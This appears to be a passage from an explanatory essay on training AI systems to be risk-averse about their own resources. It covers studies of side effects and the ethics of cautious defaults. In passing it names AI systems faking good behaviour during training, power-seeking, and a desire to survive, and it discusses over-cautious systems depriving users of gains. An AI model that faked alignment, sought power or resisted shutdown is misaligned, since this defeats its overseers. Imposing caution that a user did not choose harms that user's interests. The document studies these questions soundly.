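The largest consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which appeared in all four models. This could interfere with delayed payment for work that is hard to assess. If a system discounted future money at 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 promised for five years' time would have to rise to about $3,000 to be worth as much to it today. Short-sightedness could also make a system less likely to fake good behaviour during training, which Forethought thinks requires long-term goals. Dhoot and colleagues found smaller or less consistent changes in power-seeking and the desire to survive.

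Ordinary safety training may already make models cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty increased risk aversion in economic decisions. A 10% higher ethics score went with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk. They warn that this can discourage worthwhile risks. Qwen3-8B's 2% cooperation rate before further training suggests that any such caution may not extend to enormous prizes.

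### Taking risks for other people

A system that invests a client's savings takes risks with someone else's money. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a Rethink Priorities report, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether such systems should be cautious by default. They distinguish systems that represent a user, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, from ready-made tools, whose attitude the developer should set or tightly limit. Either way, the developer often has to choose a default before knowing who the users are.

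Buchak has proposed that, in human decisions of this kind, someone who doesn't know another person's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if every passenger would have preferred to take the risk.

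This case for caution rests on what one person may do to another without consent, so it holds even if the error costs are correct and the probabilities are known. It no longer applies once the user has stated a preference. It therefore supports a cautious default that users can change, but not a fixed tail objective.

Clatterbuck and colleagues question the principle of defaulting to caution. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client reduces the chance of a loss but deprives the client of possible gains, which the client could reasonably object to. Treating a loss as worse than an equal missed gain already assumes risk aversion, so it can't justify a cautious default to someone who doubts that assumption. They conclude that the choice of default depends partly on the developer's attitude to risk.

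Repetition also changes which risks people accept. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would agree to 100 such tosses. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of an overall loss falls from 50% to about 7%. A system that makes many small decisions for a user could therefore be too cautious if it treated each one as the user would treat a single bet. Caution about one outcome can also make a system reckless about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that speeds because its passenger is very anxious not to be late.

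Forethought's proposal concerns only the system's own resources. Forethought compares such a system to a hedge fund trader, who may be cautious with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking risks with the fund's money. Current training doesn't fully separate caution about the system's own resources from caution on others' behalf. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, caution about the model's own money carried over, though more weakly, to choices about lives saved and money for a user. A developer who trains a system to accept modest payments for itself therefore has to check whether it has become too cautious with its users' savings.
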